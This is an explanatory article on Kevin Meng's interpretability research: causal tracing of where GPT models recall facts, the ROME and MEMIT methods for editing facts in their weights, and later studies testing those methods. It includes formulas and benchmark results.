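# Kevin Meng on locating and editing factual knowledge inside language models

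## Tracing where GPT recalls a fact (2020–2022), and later checks on the method

Kevin Meng is a machine-learning researcher who studies how language models store facts. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he was lead author of two papers: ROME (2022), which traced where GPT models recall a fact and changed single facts in their weights, and MEMIT (2022–2023), which changed thousands at once. According to his CV, he began this research in August 2020, at MIT's computer science laboratory and at Northeastern University, where he worked with the group of David Bau, who shared first authorship of the ROME paper. Meng also spent part of 2021 at NVIDIA, modelling how drugs interact with their targets, and in January 2023 he co-founded a database start-up, Ember Labs. His master's thesis under Jacob Andreas, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language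 Models* (2024), covers both the tracing and the editing.

### Transformers and their MLP layers

GPT-2 XL, the model Meng traced most closely, is a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and every layer adds to that vector. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. For token $i$ after layer $l$,

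$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part) processes each token's vector separately and moves nothing between tokens. The prediction comes from the last token's hidden state after the last layer. So if a prompt names the Space Needle early on and "Seattle" is to come out at the end, attention has to carry something about the Space Needle to the end of the prompt. Meng wanted to know at what point on that route "Seattle" enters.

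Meng and his co-authors wrote each fact as a tuple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to predict the object.

There was already some reason to look in the MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has nearly the same form as a lookup table. Leaving out small terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is

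$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, and the matching row of $V$ is its value. The closer the input lies to a key, the larger the coefficient on its value, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 stretches of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer to text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the real continuation of its key's top example only about 3.5% of the time, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Patterns like these are also quite different from facts about named people and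 places.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. One example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenters save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and will probably get the answer wrong.
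3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. Everything after that point runs on without interference.

If "Seattle" comes back in the third run, the restored state was carrying something that the answer needs. Repeating the third run for every token and every layer gives a map. The scheme adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and two of its quantities recur in all the later arguments. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right object in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. Then

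$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much restoring one clean state raises that probability again.

Meng's group averaged both effects over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States near the end of the prompt in the last layers necessarily had large indirect effects, since the prediction is computed directly from them. A second cluster, more surprisingly, appeared much earlier, at the last token of the subject ("le", the end of "Needle"). Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7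 points on average, nearly half of the amount lost to the noise.

A hidden state is a running sum of attention and MLP outputs, so Meng and his colleagues next tested which of the two had supplied the information. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers of one type together. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

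They also tested whether the MLP layers themselves recalled the fact or only passed information along. They restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, which showed that the effect had depended on later MLP layers. States in the higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between low and high layers. This suggests that the MLP layers in between perform a lookup, with low-layer states as its input and high-layer states holding its result.

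Some individual facts did not follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, presumably because "Windows" alone is enough to identify the manufacturer. The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mostly on the title "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a cue than recall. The overall pattern was broadly the same in four other models, from GPT-2 Medium up to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible role, and Meng's group acknowledged that it might store some of the facts in those models.

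### The hypothesis and its vocabulary

From these maps, Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP layer in the middle of the network takes in a vector that identifies a subject and outputs properties of that subject. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. On this account, recall happens in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers hardly matters, so any of them could hold any fact. This conjecture is bold, and it is convenient because it justifies trying to write a new fact into a single layer, as ROME does.

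*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, made a stronger claim in its wording. It called the idea the "Localized Knowledge Hypothesis" and linked the early site to knowing an abstract fact and the late site to saying a concrete word. In its opening example, the team copied single hidden states from a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. At the two sites, this could change the model's answer for O'Neal's sport to soccer. The final version has "factual associations" in its title and "Localized Factual Association Hypothesis" in its text. This wording claims only that the model links a subject with an object, and leaves open whether that amounts to knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues still use the older language on the project page, which opens with "Knowing differs from saying".

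### Noise, metrics and windows

The result of a trace depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Meng's group had tried noise from different distributions and had also corrupted the token after the subject. The map stayed much the same as long as the noise was strong enough to do measurable damage, but all of these checks used noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler method, swapping the subject for another of the same kind. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", an ordinary sentence with its own answer, Rome.

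They built 145 such pairs from the prompts in Meng's dataset and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The familiar peak around layer 16 appeared when they used noise but nearly disappeared when they swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak.

Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that the model wasn't trained on noisy embeddings, so noise may disrupt parts of it unrelated to the missing subject. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from a task other than factual recall, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". When the prompt is clean, certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) put an average weight of 0.58 on "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" split the weight almost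 evenly, with 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier set of heads that influence these. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name when the prompt had been corrupted by a swap, and recovered about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted by noise.

The choice of score also matters. Meng's group measured the probability of the right answer. An alternative is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

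| Way of spoiling the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio below 1 means the last subject token mattered less than the middle ones. The evidence for the "last token" part of the hypothesis therefore depends to a fair degree on scoring by probability.

Restoring several MLP layers together gave a higher peak than restoring them one by one and summing the effects. With Meng's own noise and metric, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers. The peak was weak when layers were restored one at a time. Several layers may jointly do something that none does alone, in which case the result is real but applies to the window rather than to any single layer.

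These findings apply most directly to the 6.6-point figure for the MLP layers, which was measured using noise, probability and a ten-layer window together. They apply less directly to the 8.7 points at layer 15, which came from single hidden states, a measurement that Zhang and Nanda did not repeat. The Rapinoe example used a swap and showed both sites, though it covers only one pair of athletes. Zhang and Nanda did not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J they found sharper peaks with swaps than with noise. They recommended swapping subjects where possible, scoring by logit difference, and starting with single layers.

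In the abstract of the thesis he completed eight months later, Meng still called factual recall "a sparse, localizable computation in the MLP weights" of the GPT models he studied. Others have followed the advice on metrics. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), for instance, scores its traces by the gap between the true object and a decoy, such as Virginia versus Milan for the location of Virginia State Route 33.

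### Tracing on other models

Recent studies mostly find the same broad pattern but differ on the details. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied Meng's procedure to four models and found an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site in all of them. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, learn from the text on both sides of a gap, so the early site is not limited to models that read only from left to right.

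The evidence on the Qwen family conflicts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers play the key role in GPT-type models, while in Qwen-based models the associations are located more in attention. The diffusion study also found a contribution from early attention in Qwen, but it was secondary to the same main MLP site. The safest conclusion is that the split between MLP and attention varies with the architecture and perhaps with the test.

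The finding that facts are recalled in the middle layers also generalizes poorly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied tracing to GPT-2 small using two facts, the sports played by Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, and found an effect from the first MLP layer through the sixth. A separate analysis in the same paper found that the link from athlete to sport was already present after the first MLP layer.

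*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that rewording a fact can change the layer that a trace points to. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" pointed to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. Other facts behaved similarly. This is compatible with Meng's hypothesis that recall is spread over a range of interchangeable layers. On that account, however, a trace cannot be used to choose which layer to edit.

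### How the answer gets out

Two studies from 2023 examined what happens inside the model between the subject and the answer. Mor Geva, the lead author of the key–value memory paper, was responding partly to a finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits can succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut connections inside the model instead of corrupting the input. They used about 1,200 of Meng's prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

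First they stopped the last token from attending to the subject over a window of neighbouring layers. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

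Next they looked at what the subject's hidden state contains by the time attention draws on it. They decoded the state as if it were the final one and listed its 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Close to half of the tokens on such lists also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. Zhang and Nanda's worry about unnatural inputs applies to zeroing as well as to noise. But the two methods disrupt the model in quite different ways and both point to the MLP layers at the subject, which is better support than either would give alone. The layers found by zeroing are a good deal earlier than the "middle" layers Meng identified.

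In a larger correction, Geva and colleagues found that attention picks one property of the subject out of many, rather than copying a finished result to the end of the prompt as Meng had described. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. When attention supplied the answer this way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state at that point. In 30.2% of these cases (39.3% in GPT-J), an attention head's own weights mapped the subject to the answer, so at least some of what the model stores about subjects is in the attention layers.

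Meng was a co-author of the second study. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the step from subject to answer really is. In principle it runs through many nonlinear layers. They tested whether one linear map per relation could replace all of them:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state at its last token, and the output approximates the final hidden state, from which the model produces the object. They obtained $W_r$ without training, by taking the derivative of the model's own computation and averaging it over eight examples of the relation. The derivative measures how the final state changes when the subject's state changes slightly. The constant $\beta$ corrects for this estimate's tendency to be too small.

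Hernandez and colleagues tried 47 relations, including facts, common sense, word forms and social stereotypes. For 48% of them, the map recovered the model's answer for most subjects. Inverting the map gives the change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and such changes tended to succeed for relations with accurate maps (a correlation of 0.84). The map worked less well for the other relations, which suggests that the model can retrieve similar-looking facts in different ways. For a company's chief executive, no linear method matched GPT-J's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. They suspect that there are too many possible names for a linear code at one layer to represent.

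Where the linear map does fit, it can recover a fact from a hidden state even when the model is not about to output that fact. The team tried to mislead GPT-J with prompts such as one that states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then leaves the sentence for the model to finish. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the hidden states at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true object first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

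## Writing facts into the weights: ROME and MEMIT (2022–2023)

If the middle MLP layers look up facts about a subject, overwriting one entry in one of those layers should change one fact. Meng tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Most of its mathematics came from David Bau's earlier work on image-generating networks.

### Bau's method for editing image generators

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the rules an image generator follows. In one example, a user copied a rider's helmet from one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and marked a few more horse heads. After about eight seconds of computing, the network generated new pictures of horses wearing hats. Another edit made trees grow out of church towers.

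They treated one layer of the network as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. Such a memory is a matrix $W$ that stores pairs of vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, so that multiplying the matrix by the key gives approximately the value ($Wk_i \approx v_i$). Retrieval is exact if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, but the number of such keys can't exceed the number of dimensions they have. Teuvo Kohonen, one of the idea's originators, avoided this limit by accepting small errors and choosing the $W$ that minimizes the sum of their squares. In the image generator, a key describes what is at one spot in the picture, such as the top of a horse's head, and the value is the patch of shapes that the layer draws there.

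Bau and colleagues then found that adding a rank-one matrix gives one key a new value with as little error as possible for all the others. The rows of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single vector. Here, that vector's direction depends only on the edited key and the statistics of keys in general, and the new value determines only the multiples. Layers of an image generator apply nonlinear steps after the matrix, so Bau's group had to find the multiples by numerical search.

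Meng and colleagues adopted this framework for language models. No nonlinear step separates the matrix they wanted to edit from the layer's output, so they could calculate the multiples exactly with a formula. But they needed a new way to obtain the value, since a user can't paste a fact into a sentence's hidden states by hand.

### The three steps of ROME

ROME edits $W$, the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer. The key $k$ is the vector that goes into $W$, and the value $v$ is the vector that comes out. This key is the whole pattern of activity at the subject's last token, whereas each of Geva's keys was a single row of the first matrix.

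Suppose the edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris. Meng and colleagues edit a single middle layer, chosen with the help of causal tracing. To find the key, they use the model to generate 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, put each one before the subject's name, and record the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token. The key $k$ is the average of these vectors. Averaging makes it depend less on the text before the name.

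The second step finds the value and leaves the weights alone. It searches for a vector $z$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when $z$ replaces the layer's output at the last subject token. The best $z$ becomes $v$. The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\|\, P[x \mid p']\big)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the unaltered model gives, and $P_z$ is the probability with $z$ in place. $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt, and the $x_j$ are the $N$ random snippets. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares how the model continues $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", with and without $z$, and so penalizes any $z$ that changes how the model classifies the Space Needle.

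The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix, and $\top$ turns a column vector into a row. $v - Wk$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the column vector $\Lambda$ is that difference, rescaled. The columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer already stores, and $C = KK^\top$ measures how often and how strongly those keys point in each direction. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng's group estimated $C$ by running the model on Wikipedia text.

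If $W$ minimizes the squared error for the stored keys $K$ and their values $V$, then $WC = VK^\top$. Requiring that $W'k = v$ adds one term, giving $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^\top$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update formula. Substituting this into $W'k = v$ gives $\Lambda$. The derivation assumes that training left $W$ at this exact optimum, which is an idealization.

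A small example shows what $C$ does. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ is what a memory would have if it had stored the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. At present $Wk = (1,1)$, so the gap is $(2,0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k$ is 1.25, so $\Lambda = (1.6, 0)$. The edited matrix is

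$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

It maps $k$ to $(3,1)$, as required. The output for the common key $(1,0)$ shifts by 0.4, and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ shifts by 1.6. Since $k$ overlaps equally with both, an update that ignored $C$ would have shifted each by 1. Including $C$ therefore reduces the change for common keys and increases it for rare ones. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, describes $C^{-1}k$ as the "unskewed" direction of the key.

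The relation, "is located in", affects only the value. The key identifies the Space Needle regardless of the rest of the sentence, so the edited layer outputs the new value even when the question is about the tower's height. This is why the second step needs its penalty on drift.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Meng's group compared ROME with fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement (here at one layer only), and with a constrained version of fine-tuning that keeps every weight close to its old value. They also compared it with KE (Knowledge Editor) and MEND, two auxiliary networks trained in advance to predict the weight change for a new fact. They tested each network as released and after retraining it on each benchmark's data.

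The older benchmark, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), comes from question answering. The test used 10,000 records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact, and counted how often the model's top answer was correct. It proved a poor test of side effects because zsRE draws the unrelated fact at random, whereas an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. Peter Hase and colleagues had also observed that standard benchmarks often test only changes that are already likely under the model.

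Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. Each record starts from a true fact tuple, such as (Eiffel Tower, city location, Paris), in ParaRel, an existing collection with hand-written prompts for every relation. The team chose a false object, such as Rome, from those that occur with the same relation. They added two rewordings of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object, such as the Louvre. They picked these neighbours because their vectors lie close to the subject's, where a linear edit is most likely to do damage. They also included prompts for generating free text, to be compared with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property.

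The main metrics are:

- Efficacy: the share of edits after which the false object is more probable than the true one.
- Generalization: the same share, measured on the rewordings.
- Specificity: the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the true object is still the more probable.
- Score: the harmonic mean of these three, which a single low figure pulls down sharply.

CounterFact also includes a fluency measure, which falls when the generated text becomes repetitive, and a consistency measure based on vocabulary shared with the Wikipedia articles. It is more lenient than zsRE in one respect, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one and needn't be the model's top answer.

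All figures below are percentages for GPT-2 XL, apart from the last column. The CounterFact figures come from 7,500 records.

| Editor | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | CounterFact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
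| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KE | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE, retrained | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, retrained | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Retrained MEND looks like the best editor on zsRE, with no visible side effects. On CounterFact, however, the model it edited preferred the false object for about 19 out of 20 neighbouring prompts. A model edited this way to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would tend to place the Louvre there too. ROME lost less than three points of specificity compared with the unedited model. On GPT-J, with 2,000 records, ROME scored 91.5, while the runner-up, constrained fine-tuning, scored 68.7.

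Results were similar for free text. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME generated text saying that he collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as the unedited model had (wrongly) done. The models edited with KE and MEND described Millikan as a medical scientist too. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The automatic fluency scores of the two methods were almost identical (621.9 and 621.4), so they did not capture the difference that readers noticed.

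Meng and colleagues also checked their tracing results by running ROME at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. When they instead edited attention near the end of the prompt, the new answer did not generalize at all to other wordings. They took these results as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts, but later tests have challenged that inference.

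### MEMIT

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) first tried repeating ROME on GPT-J to change many facts. This worked for up to 10 CounterFact edits and began to degrade at 32. One likely reason is that $C$ stays fixed across edits, so it doesn't protect the keys of earlier ones.

MEMIT writes all the facts at once and spreads the weight changes across several layers. Causal tracing on 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly pointed to layers 3 to 8 as the ones to edit.

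1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a target hidden state $z_i$ for the last subject token after layer 8. With $z_i$ in place, the model gives the new object. This resembles ROME's second step, but the target is the whole hidden state rather than one layer's MLP output.
2. Starting at layer 3, MEMIT measures the gap between each target and the present hidden state at layer 8, and assigns the current layer an equal share of it. Layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 the whole remainder.
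3. One update to the layer's matrix writes these shares for all facts at once. MEMIT then runs the model again to collect fresh keys and gaps before moving up a layer.

The update in the last step is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the changes in output those facts require. $C_0$, which has the same role as $C$, is the average of $kk^\top$ over sample text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) that sets how heavily the old associations are weighted relative to the new ones.

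*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value. MEMIT only minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs, and this relaxation allows a formula for whole batches. In the small example above, with $C_0 = C$, the MEMIT update would map $k$ to about $(2.11, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$. This is a little over half of the needed change, and the shifts for the old keys shrink to 0.22 and 0.89. In the full method, later layers can make up part of such a shortfall because MEMIT measures the remaining gap again at each layer.

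Meng and colleagues tested batches of up to 10,000 CounterFact edits, after removing any that contradicted each other. ROME was still slightly better at small numbers on reworded prompts, probably because of its exact constraint, and slightly worse on specificity. MEND was effective for a single edit, declined rapidly from six, and had no effect left before 1,000. At 10,000 edits the results were:

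| Model and editor | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
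| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

ROME ruined the model. Its scores were about 50%, which is what random guessing would give, since each metric compares the probabilities of two objects. MEND's specificity was high only because it left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning inserted the facts, but its fluency score reflects what Meng's group called "complete generation failure". MEMIT lowered specificity by about ten points on each model, which is much more than ROME did with a single edit but small for 10,000 edits.

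The results were similar when the team inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. MEMIT scored 96.7% on efficacy and 89.7% on paraphrases, compared with 69.6% and 64.8% for fine-tuning. Repeated ROME edits reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%.

The comparison favours MEMIT in one way, because ROME had to make its edits one after another while MEMIT wrote all 10,000 in a single batch. The experiment doesn't show how MEMIT would perform under sequential editing, which keeping a model up to date over months would require. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, which was faster than ROME (12.3 hours) but much slower than fine-tuning (about 29 minutes) or MEND (98 seconds). The team's code computed the target states one at a time, though most of them could have been computed in parallel.

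Meng and colleagues compared 27 kinds of relation, with 300 edits each, and found some harder to edit than others. Every method had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays. For this relation and the one linking products to companies, MEMIT gained generalization only by losing specificity. When a batch of up to 700 facts mixed two kinds of relation, the result was close to the average of the two kinds edited separately.

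### Purposes and limits of editing

The project page gives two reasons for locating facts: Meng and colleagues wanted to understand large neural networks and to be able to fix specific errors in them. Meng and Bau presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. The MEMIT paper, supported by an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, had more ambitious practical aims. Its introduction mentions keeping search models up to date with breaking news, and Meng and colleagues asked at the end whether interpretability-based methods might become a common alternative to fine-tuning.

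Both methods edit a fact in one direction only. Teaching a model that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple does not teach it that the chief executive of Apple is Tim Cook, which needs a separate edit. This is because the edit is attached to the key for "Tim Cook", and a prompt about Apple produces a different key. Neither paper covers spatial, numerical or logical knowledge, and the MEMIT paper also lists procedures and symmetric relations as outside its scope.

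Meng and colleagues also found that even after a successful edit, a model produces further plausible claims that have no basis in evidence, as with Curie's vaccine. They warned against treating language models, edited or not, as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings. They also pointed out that people can use the same method to insert misinformation.

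## What later tests of the edits found (2023–2026)

ROME worked best in the layers that tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that those layers store facts. But they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase's group took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. For every fact and layer they computed two fractions:

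$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P'[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}, \qquad \text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{*,\,\text{clean}}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]}$$

$P'$ is the probability in the edited model. The rewrite score is the rise in the false object's probability after the edit, divided by the largest possible rise. The tracing effect is Meng's indirect effect divided by the total effect, measured by restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers together.

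Edits generally did not succeed more where the tracing effect was larger, though they should if tracing shows where facts are stored. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet the edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

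These percentages are a little less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rewordings and neighbouring facts instead, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, the zsRE dataset, or editing by MEMIT or fine-tuning. They also made the editing task more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to bring out the correct answer when the subject was noisy, but tracing still explained only about three further percentage points of the variance.

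So tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. The result is still compatible with the claim that MLP layers at the last subject token help recall facts, and Hase's group credits tracing with revealing that role. To explain the result, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to Meng's own conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. But the result undercuts the use of successful edits as evidence of storage. If an edit at layer 6 can override a fact that tracing places at layer 18, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In one of its examples, the edits look like strong evidence for a location that is clearly wrong.

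Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them. Meng and his co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply.

### Side effects that CounterFact missed

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that mentioning it can change the model's answers to unrelated prompts. After ROME had edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" made the model answer "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

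Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, given "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", the model should still rate French as more likely than English. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model rated the true object as more likely after a single edit.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
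|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

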